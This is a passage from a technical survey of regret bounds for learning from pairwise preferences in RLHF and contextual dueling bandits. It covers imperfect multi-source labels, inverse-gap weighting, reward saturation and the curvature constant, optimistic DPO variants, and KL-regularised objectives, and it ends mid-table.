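The dimension d_BE is the length of the longest sequence of distributions, at any one of the H steps, in which each distribution is independent of all earlier ones at a common scale of at least ε. The distributions are either those that greedy policies produce or single state-action pairs, and the bound uses whichever choice gives the smaller dimension. Wang and colleagues' reduction can also reuse reward-based algorithms for problems where this dimension is small.

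Feng and Fu give a regret bound of order κH√(d_BE · T · log N), where N is the bracketing number, a close relative of the covering number. The bound grows with T at the same rate as Wu and Sun's but requires stronger assumptions. The class must be complete, meaning that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any candidate gives another member of the class. The main analysis also assumes that the transition probabilities are available. Posterior sampling requires enlarging the class to include every posterior that might arise, which Feng and Fu acknowledge may make the bound linear in T for a finite class. They give κ as 2 for the logistic function, but it is at least 4 and grows like e^H over the range they assume.

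The proof also has a difficulty, because it bounds the error at each step separately, while comparisons reveal only differences in total reward. Moving reward from one step to another can leave every total unchanged, so comparisons can't always determine the error at each step. Wu and Sun work with differences in total reward for this reason. The √T rate for this method is therefore tentative until a proof resolves this difficulty.

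### Several imperfect sources of preferences

The results so far assume that every answer comes from the same preference function. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) instead studies M sources, such as annotators or reward models, that all label the same pair of trajectories, one from the learned policy and one from a fixed reference policy. Only the learned policy counts towards regret, which measures the gap between how often the best policy would beat the reference policy and how often the learned policy does.

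An ideal rater would prefer the learner's trajectory in episode t with probability p_t, while source m does so with probability p_t^m. The model limits the total deviation of each source:

Σ_t |p_t^m − p_t| ≤ ω.

The deviations may depend on the past and differ between sources. If a source's probabilities are off by 0.01 in each of 10,000 episodes, ω is 100.

For general classes, regret is of order

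√(d_pref · T · log N_pref / M) + ω(d_pref + d_trans) + √(d_trans · H · T · log N_trans),

apart from logarithms and a small approximation term. Averaging M labels reduces random noise, so the first term shrinks as M grows. The third doesn't, because extra labels for the same trajectories give no new information about the dynamics. The paper's headline rate of √(T/M) + ω therefore applies only when the learner knows the dynamics. Chen and Zhong's extension to comparisons of n trajectories shows the same pattern. For a fixed number of trajectories, it reduces the preference term by a factor of √n and leaves the order of the transition term unchanged.

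The second term is the regret added by imperfect labels. To keep it proportional to ω, the algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which it was very uncertain, since a biased label has the most influence where other data are scarce. Without these weights, bias can add much more regret. In the paper's example, a standard optimistic method that treats the labels as unbiased has regret of at least order ω√T, up to the maximum of T. With ω = 100 and T = 10,000, ω√T equals T, so the regret is already linear.

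A lower bound of order max(√(T/M), ω) shows that some additive dependence on ω is unavoidable. Suppose there are two actions, and the better one beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/T while the other beats it half the time. If every source answers by tossing a fair coin, each source's total deviation is at most ω, and the answers do not depend on which action is better. Averaged over the two possibilities for the better action, the learner chooses the worse one half the time and has regret of ω/2. Adding more sources does not help, because they all toss fair coins. The argument does not show that the factor d_pref + d_trans in front of ω is necessary.

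If the sources have a constant bias, ω grows in proportion to T, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret for every set of sources within the budget. The algorithm also needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and its guarantee no longer holds if the true ω exceeds that limit. With linear rewards and known dynamics, setting the limit to √(T/M) preserves the rate achieved with perfect labels.

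## Regression-based exploration: the number of actions in place of the eluder dimension

The regret of an optimistic learner depends on the eluder dimension because the learner may keep encountering options about which its data provide little information. A learner can avoid this dependence by showing every option with some probability, and showing the options it predicts to be good with higher probability. Its regret then depends on the number of options, K, and on how well it predicts outcomes.

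### Inverse-gap weighting

*Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) studies ordinary rewards, where the learner picks one action per round and observes its reward. The learner gets all its predictions from an online regression oracle, which can be any method that predicts the chosen action's reward before observing it. The squared differences between the predictions and the true mean rewards must sum to at most a known limit, Reg_Sq, for any sequence of contexts and actions. This limit can be 2 log N for a class of N candidates and d log(T/d) for rewards that are linear in d features.

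Let ŷ(a) be the predicted reward of action a, and let b be the action with the highest prediction. The learner picks each other action with probability

p(a) = 1 / (K + γ(ŷ(b) − ŷ(a)))

and picks b with the remaining probability. A larger γ means less exploration, as this example with four actions shows.

| Action | Predicted reward | Probability with γ = 20 | Probability with γ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
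| 1 | 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.940 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.006 |

If the predictions are right, exploration adds 0.09 regret per round when γ = 20 and 0.014 when γ = 200. It never adds more than (K − 1)/γ, because each action's probability times its predicted gap is less than 1/γ.

The predictions may also be wrong, and the best action a* may look bad. Suppose the learner underestimates its reward by e. Since the learner picks a* with probability p(a*), the expected squared error in this round is at least p(a*)e². For any e,

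e ≤ (γ/4) · p(a*)e² + 1/(γ p(a*)).

By the sampling formula, the last term equals K/γ plus the predicted gap between b and a*. But the true reward of a* exceeds the highest prediction by only e minus that same gap, so the gap cancels. The full calculation gives

expected regret in a round ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) · expected squared error.

Summing over T rounds and choosing γ of order √(KT/Reg_Sq) gives regret of order √(KT · Reg_Sq), which is √(KT log N) for a finite class. Because the inequality holds in each round separately, for any predictions and any true rewards, the proof does not use the step where the eluder dimension enters the analysis of optimism.

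No method that works with every oracle can avoid the factor √K, because with K unrelated actions and no contexts, an oracle can achieve Reg_Sq of order log K, but the best possible regret is of order √(KT). The method also tolerates small failures of realizability. If the best candidate is wrong by at most ε everywhere, regret increases by order ε√K · T.

### Choosing a distribution over pairs

Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021) extend the method to comparisons in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*. They represent general preferences as scores, f(x, a, b) = 2P(x, a, b) − 1, which range from −1 when a always loses to 1 when it always wins. They assume that the learner's class contains the true score function.

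Their measure, best-response regret, is defined using a hypothetical opponent who knows the true preferences and the probabilities with which the learner picks its options, but not the outcome of the draw. The opponent chooses its best reply in each round, and the regret is its average expected score against the learner's two options. This is close to the measure of Wang, Hong and Wang, but it counts both options and uses scores, which are twice as large as the winning probability minus 1/2. Always showing A twice in the three-rater cycle therefore adds 1/3 per round instead of 1/6. If the opponent could see the draw, it could gain in every round when the preferences form a cycle, and no learner could guarantee sublinear regret.

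Each round of their algorithm, MinMaxDB, has four steps.

1. The oracle predicts a score Ŷ(a, b) for every pair of options in the current context.
2. The learner finds a distribution p over options such that every option i satisfies Σ_b Ŷ(i, b)p(b) + 2/(γp(i)) ≤ 5K/γ.
3. It draws both options independently from p and shows them.
4. It passes the pair and the outcome to the oracle.

The sum in step 2 is the predicted advantage of option i over the learner's mixture. If i's predicted loss to the mixture is g, the condition requires p(i) to be at least 2/(5K + γg), which is a form of inverse-gap weighting. In the three-rater cycle with accurate predictions and γ = 450, no option may have a predicted advantage above 0.033, so the learner must choose the three with almost equal probability.

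A suitable p always exists when γ ≥ 2K. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove this by treating step 2 as a game in which the learner picks p and an adversary picks a distribution q over the conditions to maximize their average. If the adversary had to move first, the learner could copy q, adding a little probability to every option so that none has probability zero. A distribution has no advantage over itself, so the predicted advantage is close to zero and the total is at most 5K/γ. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the learner can do equally well when it moves first. Finding p is a convex problem that takes time polynomial in K, and the learner never has to search a confidence set.

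As with ordinary rewards, the regret in each round is at most 5K/γ plus γ/4 times the expected squared error. There are K² pairs, but the bound contains only K because the learner draws its second option from the same mixture. It needs to know how each option performs against that mixture, which is one number per option. The total best-response regret is at most

√(5KT · Reg_Sq), for T ≥ 4K · Reg_Sq.

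For N candidates, the bound is of order √(KT log N). Under the Bradley–Terry model with rewards in [−B, B], a reward gap is at most 2 + 2B times the corresponding score. The bound therefore also holds for two-option regret measured in rewards, up to an extra factor that grows only linearly in B.

Saha and Krishnamurthy call this rate optimal but do not prove a matching lower bound. In a later paper, discussed below, Sekhari and colleagues prove that regret of order √(KT) is unavoidable in duels. For ordinary rewards, Foster and Rakhlin cite a 2012 result that makes √(KT log N) the optimal rate for general finite classes.

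The bound can be far from optimal for particular classes. With no contexts and no structure, the learner must estimate about K² preferences, so log N is of order K². The bound is then of order √(K³T), which is K times the best rate. With linear scores, the bound is of order √(dKT), which is better than the d√T of optimistic methods only when there are fewer options than features. For d = 100, the factor in front of √T is 20 with four options and 316 with a thousand, compared with 100 for optimistic methods.

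### When the exchange helps

In the class with a single good option among K, the eluder dimension d_E is already about K, so replacing it with K does not improve the bound. Both approaches have bounds of order √(KT log K).

The result changes if the uncertainty is about the prompts. Suppose there are a million prompts, each with two answers, A and B. B wins 75% of comparisons on every prompt except one, where A wins 75%. The class has one candidate for each possible exception, so log N is 13.8 and K is 2. The eluder dimension is about a million, because comparisons on past prompts can't be used to tell whether the next prompt is the exception.

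An optimistic learner compares A with B on every new prompt. If prompts arrive uniformly at random, this happens in about 632,000 of the first million rounds and adds regret of 1/4 each time, or 158,000 in total. The regret bound for MinMaxDB is about 16,600. Once its oracle predicts that B wins almost everywhere, MinMaxDB rarely shows A. It will probably handle the exceptional prompt badly, but that prompt comes up only about once in a million rounds. Foster and Rakhlin point out that both optimism and Thompson sampling can have regret proportional to N in classes without special structure.

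The advantage is also large for some nonlinear rewards. For ordinary rewards, Foster and Rakhlin prove a regret bound of order √K · T^(3/4) for a class that includes single ReLU neurons with bounded weights. This bound does not depend on the input dimension, whereas the eluder dimension grows exponentially with it. They also show that T^(3/4) is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, for certain neural networks with bounded weight norms.

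These guarantees are only as good as the oracle's. The theorem applies to any regression method with a bound on its errors when past predictions influence which data arrive next. Foster and Rakhlin leave open whether a method that fits a fixed dataset well can replace an online oracle and still give optimal regret.

### Competing with a class of policies

A learner can also do without a model of preferences. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, start from a finite class Π of policies, such as a set of decision trees. They compare the learner with the single policy that, over the whole run, would have done best against the options shown. Their regret is

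max over π in Π of ½ Σ_t [f_t(π(x_t), a_t) + f_t(π(x_t), b_t)],

where f_t contains the true scores in round t. The target is a von Neumann winner over the policies in Π. Dudík and colleagues prefer it to the Borda and Copeland winners partly because those can change when a class contains several copies of the same policy, as large classes often do.

According to Saha and Krishnamurthy, the best possible rate for this regret is √(KT log|Π|), which depends on the size of the policy class instead of the number of candidate preference functions. The method that achieves this rate runs two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other, as Saha and Gaillard's method does. It doesn't require realizability, but its running time and memory grow in proportion to |Π|, so it is impractical for very large classes. Dudík and colleagues also give faster methods that rely on a classification routine,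 but according to Saha and Krishnamurthy, the regret of that approach is of order T^(2/3).

Best-response regret is stricter than policy regret because it lets the opponent choose a new reply in every round. Policy regret exceeds it by at most about √(T log|Π|). But without realizability, no learner can guarantee sublinear best-response regret, while sublinear policy regret is still possible.

It is an open problem whether a method can be fast, achieve the √T rate, and work without assuming realizability. Saha and Krishnamurthy illustrate the difficulty with three options. Option a always beats b, a ties with c, and b beats c by a tiny margin. To measure that margin, the learner must compare b with c, which adds regret of 1/2 each time because a always beats b. Fast methods for ordinary rewards rely on accurate estimates of every policy's regret, and in this example those estimates would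 take a number of comparisons proportional to T. The argument does not rule out a method that avoids these estimates.

### Asking for fewer comparisons

The methods so far use a comparison in every round. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) let the learner decide when to ask for one. They assume transitive preferences, so that every context has a best option.

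The AURORA algorithm keeps the candidate models that fit past answers and lists every option that is best under at least one of them. If the list has one option, the algorithm shows it twice and doesn't ask for a comparison. Otherwise it draws two options at random and asks the person to compare them. It draws uniformly from the list until its accumulated uncertainty reaches a limit of order √T, then uses a form of inverse-gap weighting.

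Let Δ be the smallest score by which the best option beats any other, over all contexts. For a finite class, leaving out constants and further logarithms, regret is at most

min{ √(KT log N), K² (log N)² d_E/Δ },

and the number of questions is at most

min{ T, K³ (log N)³ d_E²/Δ² }.

The eluder dimension reappears in the second part of each bound because the proof counts the rounds in which the learner is still unsure. If two options remain on the list, two candidates must disagree about some pair by at least Δ, and the eluder dimension limits how often this can happen.

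Logarithmic regret requires some structure in the class beyond a small log N and a large gap. Foster and Rakhlin construct a problem with two actions, at most √(2T) candidates and a gap of 1/4, in which every algorithm has regret of at least √T/16.

In both bounds, the second part is smaller once T exceeds K³(log N)³d_E²/Δ². With four options, a million candidates, d_E = 10 and Δ = 0.2, this takes about 420 million rounds. Sekhari and colleagues cite only around 30,000 pieces of human feedback for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. The bounds therefore show that the number of questions can stop growing in proportion to T, but not that this happens at a practical scale. Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that the dependence of the number of questions on d_E can be improved.

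They also apply the method to tasks with H steps, in which an expert compares two next actions by how well it would do if it took over after each one. The learner runs one copy of AURORA per step, and its regret against the expert is at most H times the single-step bound. Unlike the bounds for comparisons of whole trajectories, this one has no term for learning the transitions, because the expert's answers already reflect later steps. The learner can outperform an expert whose policy is poor.

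### Large and continuous sets of options

For free-form text, K is the number of possible answers, which is so large that a bound growing with √K is vacuous. A useful bound has to depend on some structure among the answers instead of on K. For ordinary rewards, Foster and Rakhlin extend their method to actions in a ball of dimension d_A, with regret of order √(d_A · T · Reg_Sq). SpannerIGW, an algorithm in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), also handles continuous actions with a linear structure. If the learner has a routine for optimising over the actions, the algorithm's running time does not depend on how many there are.

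Recent work on preferences also relies on structure. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Saha and Schapire that handles continuous actions under best-response regret when the objective is linear in the action. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) studies preferences that change gradually as the actions do. Its algorithm divides the action space more finely where good actions seem to lie. In simulations on a two-dimensional square, it clearly outperformed a uniform grid. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) models rewards with a neural network and bounds the final policy's worst shortfall by order √(d̃/T), where d̃ is the effective dimension of the features. This bound does not cover regret during learning.

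For a language model, a developer could keep K small by sampling eight answers to each prompt and letting the algorithm choose among them. K would then be 8 no matter how many texts the model could produce. But regret would measure the learner only against the best of those eight, so it could be low even if there were a much better answer that the model almost never generates.

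## Large reward gaps: removing exponential dependence on the reward range

The bounds for optimistic learners under the Bradley–Terry model contain the curvature constant κ, the largest value of 1/σ′ over possible reward gaps. If rewards lie in [−B, B], the largest gap is 2B and

κ = 1/σ′(2B) = 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B).

This factor is modest for small B, but at B = 5 it is about 22,000 and can exceed every other factor in the bound.

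### What a near-certain comparison reveals

The slope σ′ measures how much a small change in the reward gap changes the winning probability. It is 1/4 when two options have equal rewards and falls towards zero as the gap grows. Each comparison gives the learner about σ′(g)h²/2 of evidence for distinguishing a gap of g from a slightly different gap g + h. The learner therefore needs κ/4 times as many comparisons at the largest gap as it does when the rewards are equal.

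| B | Largest gap | Probability that the better option wins | κ | Comparisons needed, relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.9975 | 405 | 101 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 | 22,028 | 5,507 |

With a reward gap of 10, the worse option wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and with a gap of 8, about once in 3,000. So after 1,000 straight wins for the better option, a learner still can't tell which of the two gaps is the true one. Zhang and colleagues call this saturation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that large gaps are common in practice, for instance when a question has only one correct answer.

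### Where κ enters the proofs

Comparisons limit the errors in a learner's predicted winning probabilities, but regret counts rewards, so the proofs have to convert one into the other. For a candidate reward r and the true reward r*, the mean value theorem gives

|Δ_r(z) − Δ_{r*}(z)| = |σ(Δ_r(z)) − σ(Δ_{r*}(z))| / σ′(ξ),

where ξ lies between the two gaps. Earlier proofs replace 1/σ′(ξ) with its largest value, κ, in every round. The factor then multiplies the confidence width and, through it, the whole bound, which for linear rewards is of order κd√T.

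This step assumes the worst case. Increasing the reward gap from 8 to 10 raises the better option's probability of winning by only 0.0003, while near a tie a reward difference of about 0.001 has the same effect. The factor κ is therefore needed only if the learner keeps comparing options with very different rewards.

The regression-based method of Saha and Krishnamurthy already avoids κ. Its conversion from probabilities to rewards introduces a factor of only 2 + 2B, which is 12 at B = 5. The factor is small because the method considers how each option would do against the best one, and a large reward gap between them always puts the win probability far from 1/2. But the bound grows with √K, so the problem remained open for large sets of answers.

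### How a weak opponent slows learning

In fine-tuning, the learner usually maximises a KL-regularised objective, which is the expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref. A large η means a weak penalty. The maximiser is the Gibbs policy, under which the probability of an answer a is proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(η r(a)). Each reward function thus determines a policy, and a developer can fit the policy to comparisons directly instead of training a separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

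Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds optimism to DPO. It chooses the reward function that maximises the log-likelihood of past comparisons plus a bonus, then uses the corresponding policy. The bonus is proportional to the highest value of the regularised objective that any policy can achieve under that reward function, so it favours functions that give high rewards to answers the data have not yet ruled out.

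In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) treat XPO as a method that draws one answer from the current policy and the other from π_ref, and prove that this sampling scheme can fail for an exponentially long time. In their example, three answers have rewards 0, 2B − 2 and 2B. π_ref gives each of the two good answers probability 1/m, for some large m, and otherwise produces the worst one. Both good answers beat the worst one almost every time, so these comparisons don't show which good answer is better. The two can be compared directly only when π_ref produces one of them, which is rare.

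With probability at least 1/64, the learner's regret is at least 0.01 in every round from the second up to the smaller of m and e^(2B)/2. When B = 5 and m = 20,000, regret stays at or above that level for about 11,000 rounds. The result holds for any bonus size if η is at least 1 and m is at most e^(2Bη).

Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), by Cen and colleagues, draws both answers from the current policy, but this does not solve the problem either. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, VPO's bonus measures rewards relative to the average reward of a fixed calibration policy. Suppose one answer has reward 1, two others have reward 0, and the calibration policy usually produces the good one. If the first comparison leaves out the good answer, the learner can believe that both bad answers are far better than the good one. It then compares the bad answers with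 each other, and the results never contradict this belief.

Li and Yan show that if 2Bη is at least 3, then with probability at least 16%, VPO's regret in this example is at least 1/2 per round until round e^(2Bη)/2. They cite a penalty weight 1/η of about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT. At a weight of 0.02, η is 50, and with rewards between 0 and 1 the regret stays this high until about round 2.6 × 10^21. This happens because the learner keeps collecting preferences about one difference in reward while it is uncertain about another. Saturation is not the cause, since the true gap is only 1.

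### Opponents that improve with the learner

Li and Yan change both the comparison and the bonus. In round t, their algorithm compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. It then chooses the next reward function by likelihood plus a bonus that measures rewards relative to the current policy. The next comparison therefore tests the reward difference that the bonus treated as uncertain, and the policy used for comparison improves as the learner does.

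They analyse K unrelated answers without prompts. With no KL penalty, regret is of order

(K^(3/2) B^(3/2) + K² B) √T,

up to logarithms, which contains no exponential factor. With a penalty, regret grows like T^((1+η)/(1+2η)), an exponent of 0.505 at η = 50. A coverage term also appears, which depends on how much more probability π_ref gives to a worse answer than to a better one. The term raises this ratio to the power 1/(1 + η), so at η = 50 even a ratio of a million increases it by only about 30%.

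The dependence on K is the main weakness. With K = 1,000 answers and B = 5, the bound without a penalty falls below the worst possible regret only after about 10^12 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

SE-POPO, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, also improves the opponent, but in stages. A policy called the sampler supplies the second answer.

1. Use π_ref as the first sampler.
2. In each round, compare an answer from the current policy with one from the sampler.
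3. Choose the next policy by maximising the log-likelihood of past comparisons plus a bonus proportional to the predicted probability that the policy beats the sampler.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, make a random choice among the policies of this stage the new sampler.
5. Repeat for about 2B stages and output the last stage's policy.

The bonus in step 3 is a probability, so it can never exceed a fixed limit, however high the rewards that the learner imagines. Within a stage, the analysis bounds a preference-based regret: the probability that the best policy beats the sampler minus the probability that the learned policy does. Over T rounds, this regret is of order

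√(d T log N) + (T/η) · KL(π*, π_ref),

up to logarithms, where π* is the best policy. The analysis assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features. The first term contains the usual estimation and exploration factors, and the second is a coverage cost, which stays small if 1/η shrinks faster than 1/√T.

A lemma then converts preferences into rewards. If the learned answer y is at most 1 better than the sampler's answer y′, then

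r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 40B · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)],

where y* is the best answer. Suppose y* has reward 5 and y has reward 3. Against an opponent with reward −5, their winning probabilities differ by only 0.0003. Against an opponent with reward 3, they are 0.88 and 0.50, so the difference is easy to detect.

The lemma requires a good sampler, which π_ref may not be, but a stage with a weak sampler still makes progress. The best answer beats a weak sampler almost every time, so a policy with low preference-based regret must beat that sampler well over half the time. The policy's reward therefore exceeds the sampler's by at least a constant. After about 2B such stages, the sampler is good enough for the lemma to apply.

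The number of comparisons needed to find a policy within ε of the best is of order

d (2B)⁷ log N / ε².

A regret bound proportional to κ would replace (2B)⁷ with κ². At B = 5, (2B)⁷ is 10 million and κ² is about 485 million. But at B = 3, (2B)⁷ is about 280,000 and κ² is only about 164,000, so the polynomial bound does not help until B is somewhat larger. The result covers only the final policy and does not bound reward regret during the early stages. Bradley–Terry probabilities are also not generally linear in the features of a linear reward, so d may be larger than the number of reward features. Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to general classes with another complexity measure.

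They also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a reward model in place of human raters. On held-out prompts, the win rate after three iterations was 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO. These margins are small, and the tested version drops part of the bonus to save computation. A separate test, more relevant to saturation, varied which model generated the second answer in each comparison. Between the second and third iterations, iterative DPO's win rate against the starting model rose from 86.8% to 89.4% when the second answer came from the starting model, and from 87.0% to 91.2% when both answers came from the current policy.

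### Why it helps to charge for both options

Two-option regret encourages a learner to choose strong opponents. The reward gap between the two options is at most the sum of their shortfalls from the best option. If both are within 0.5 of the best, the gap between them is at most 0.5, so σ′ is at least 0.235, close to its maximum of 1/4. Low regret therefore keeps both options near the best one, where answers are most informative.

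First-policy regret gives no such assurance, because a learner can compare the best option with a much worse one in every round and have zero first-policy regret while learning almost nothing from the answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that controlling the regret of both options is useful even when only the first one matters. The algorithm of Li and Yan is consistent with this explanation. Its regret formally counts only the current policy, but each policy becomes the opponent in the next round, so the opponents' total regret is almost the same.

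Two papers from September 2026 use this property to remove κ from the √T term for general reward classes. In 2025, Di, He and Gu had already done so for linear rewards, and Kayal and colleagues for kernels.

### GINOP and the locally sensitive eluder dimension

Ben Yahmed and colleagues propose GINOP, an optimistic rule that adds a pair's uncertainty to the estimated rewards of its two options. Its two-option regret in round t, written ρ_t here, is at most the uncertainty ω_t of the pair shown. Bounding the sum of these uncertainties with the standard eluder dimension would reintroduce κ, so the paper defines a new eluder dimension.

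A query z is independent of earlier queries z₁, …, z_k at scale ε if some candidate r satisfies

Σᵢ KL(zᵢ; r) ≤ ε², but σ′(Δ_{r*}(z)) · (Δ_{r*}(z) − Δ_r(z))² > ε².

KL(zᵢ; r) is the KL divergence between the true answer probabilities for zᵢ and those that r predicts. The locally sensitive eluder dimension, d_σ, is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which each query is independent of the earlier ones. The weight σ′ shrinks errors that comparisons can barely detect. An error of 2 in the reward gap counts as 1 when the options tie, but as only 0.0002 when the true gap is 10. For linear rewards, d_σ is of order d, up to logarithmic factors and a factor polynomial in B.

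The proof uses the fact that the gap between the two options is at most 2ρ_t. Since σ′ changes by at most 1/4 per unit of reward, its value at the pair shown, σ′_t, satisfies

1/4 ≤ σ′_t + ρ_t/2.

Taking square roots, multiplying by ω_t and summing over rounds bounds total regret R by

2 Σ √σ′_t · ω_t + √2 Σ √ρ_t · ω_t.

An eluder argument with the new dimension limits the first sum to order √(d_σ T log N). By Cauchy–Schwarz, the second sum is at most √R · √(Σ ω_t²), and Σ ω_t² is of order κ d_σ² log N. So R ≤ a + b√R, where only b contains κ. Any such R is at most 2a + 2b², which gives regret of order

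√(d_σ T log N) + κ d_σ² log N.

For linear rewards this is d√T + κd³. The exponential factor is still present, but it no longer multiplies √T.

### SI-CDB and the localised eluder dimension

SI-CDB, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, chooses the two options separately. It fits a reward r₁ by maximum likelihood and takes the option a that r₁ ranks highest. It then searches all options b and all rewards r₂ in the confidence set for the pair that maximises

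2r₂(b) − r₁(b) − 2r₂(a).

Apart from a constant, this is the estimated reward of b plus twice the amount by which b's lead over a could exceed its estimate. With these coefficients, the sum of the two options' shortfalls is at most e₁ + 2e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the gap between a and b under r₁ and r₂, so the bound includes no error about the unknown best option.

The proof splits the rounds by whether both errors are at most a threshold u, which the algorithm doesn't need as an input. If they are, the shortfalls add up to at most 3u. The true gap between a and b is then at most 3u and the estimated gaps are at most 4u, so the proof can replace κ with 1/σ′(4u), which is about 5 at u = 0.25. The proof still needs κ for the remaining rounds, but it only has to count them, and their number grows logarithmically with T for linear rewards.

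The localised eluder dimension bounds both parts. It measures past and new errors by the KL divergence, without a separate weight. A query is independent at scale w if some candidate has total divergence of at most w on earlier queries and more than w on the new one. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which each query is independent of those before it, with w restricted to values up to a chosen limit. This limit excludes large errors, where σ can be much flatter than at the true gap.

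For fixed u, the leading term is of order √(B T log N · d_loc), where d_loc is this dimension, and the additional term is proportional to κ/u². For linear rewards, Zhang and colleagues bound d_loc by order d only if the limit on w is at most 1/(4κ). They therefore set u² = 1/κ, which turns κ/u² into κ². The resulting regret is of order

d√(BT) + d²B²κ².

### The disagreement over localisation

Both papers use results from *Eluder dimension: localise it!* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2025), including an inequality they use to construct their confidence sets. Zhang and colleagues also build on its main method, but Ben Yahmed and colleagues reject that method as "vacuous" for generalised linear models.

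According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, the method computes the eluder dimension only for candidates close to the true reward. Regret then has an extra term, which counts the rounds when the learner's estimate is not one of these candidates. For generalised linear models, a candidate is close enough only if it is accurate for every action. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that the 2025 proof instead counts rounds when the estimate is inaccurate for the chosen action. That count grows only logarithmically, but the number of rounds when the estimate is inaccurate for at least one action can grow linearly. For example, a learner might never try an obviously poor action and so never correct a large error about its reward. Every round then adds to the extra term, even if the learner always chooses the best action.

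Zhang and colleagues instead describe the localisation as a limit on the scale of errors, not on the set of candidates. Their proof sorts rounds by the errors on the pair shown, and their regret inequality contains those same errors. The proof never requires accuracy for every action, so the objection does not affect the bound for SI-CDB. Whether the objection is valid against the 2025 theorem depends on which of the two descriptions matches that paper's proof.

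### When the √T term takes over

Both papers call the terms with κ lower-order because they grow at most logarithmically with T in the linear case. At realistic values of T, these terms can still be by far the largest. The table assumes linear rewards with B = 5 and d = 10 and ignores constants and logarithms. A bound becomes informative when it falls below the worst possible regret.

| Method | Bound | √T term is largest after | Informative after |
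|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier optimistic methods | κd√T | always | 5 × 10^8 rounds |
| GINOP | d√T + κd³ | 5 × 10^12 rounds | 2 × 10^6 rounds |
| SI-CDB | d√(BT) + d²B²κ² | 3 × 10^21 rounds | 6 × 10^10 rounds |

GINOP's bound is a large improvement on the earlier bound and is smaller from about 10,000 rounds onwards, even though κd³ is its largest term for trillions of rounds. SI-CDB's bound becomes informative later than the earlier bound and is smaller only after about 3 × 10^13 rounds. With B = 1, the √T term becomes the largest in both new bounds within a million rounds.

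The powers of d and κ may come from the proofs rather than the problem. For ordinary logistic bandits, where the learner chooses one option and sees a yes-or-no outcome, Zhang and colleagues cite a bound by Faury and colleagues with κd² instead of κd³. With κd², the threshold for GINOP would fall to about 5 × 10^10 rounds.

For a moderate number of options, the regression-based bound is better than either. By the same rough calculation, (2 + 2B)√(dKT) becomes informative after about 400 rounds with 30 options and about 14 million with a million options. GINOP's bound does not depend on K, so it becomes informative sooner than the regression-based bound when there are more than about 150,000 options. SE-POPO's guarantee has neither a factor of K nor an exponential term, but it limits only the final policy's shortfall, not the regret during learning.

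### GINOP in simulations

Ben Yahmed and colleagues compared GINOP with earlier algorithms on problems with 30 options, over 2,000 rounds and 20 trials. With rewards linear in 10, 15 or 20 features, GINOP had lower regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and feel-good Thompson sampling. With a kernel model of a function that has many local peaks, it beat two methods with weaker bounds and performed about as well as the method of Kayal and colleagues. It also beat two neural-network methods when the reward was a cosine of a linear function.

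These results support the algorithm more than the theory. The linear experiments used only B = 2, for which κ is at most 57, so they do not show how regret changes as saturation gets worse. Even at B = 2, the √T term would not become the largest until about 32 million rounds. The theoretical confidence set would also be too wide to use. With ten features, it includes every candidate whose log-likelihood is within roughly 28,000 of the best, but 2,000 comparisons can separate two candidates by at most 8,000, so it would rule out none. The simulations therefore presumably used a much narrower set, to which the regret guarantee does not apply.

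Zhang and colleagues report no experiments with SI-CDB. For general classes, both algorithms must search jointly over options and plausible reward functions in every round, and neither paper gives an efficient way to do this exactly.

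## KL regularisation with optimism: logarithmic regret

In most of the bounds so far, regret depends on reward alone. Developers who fine-tune language models usually also penalise the model for moving away from the reference policy, partly because training without a penalty can damage abilities the model already had. If the penalty is strong enough, it changes the best achievable regret rate from √T to log T.

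### The objective and its solution

For a single prompt, the KL-regularised objective introduced earlier is

J(π) = E_π[r(a)] − (1/η) · KL(π, π_ref),

where KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over answers drawn from π. With many prompts, J is averaged over them. To see why the Gibbs policy maximises it, let Z = E_ref[exp(η r(a))], the average of exp(η r(a)) over answers from the reference policy, so that

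π_r(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(η r(a)) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = (1/η) log Z + (1/η) log(π_r(a)/π_ref(a)). Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = (1/η) log Z − (1/η) · KL(π, π_r).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the Gibbs policy is the unique maximiser, and its value is (1/η) log E_ref[exp(η r)]. The formula also shows that the value of any other policy π is exactly KL(π, π_r)/η below the optimum.

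In the running example, answers A, B and C have rewards 1.0, 0.6 and 0. Suppose the reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | Penalty | Value |
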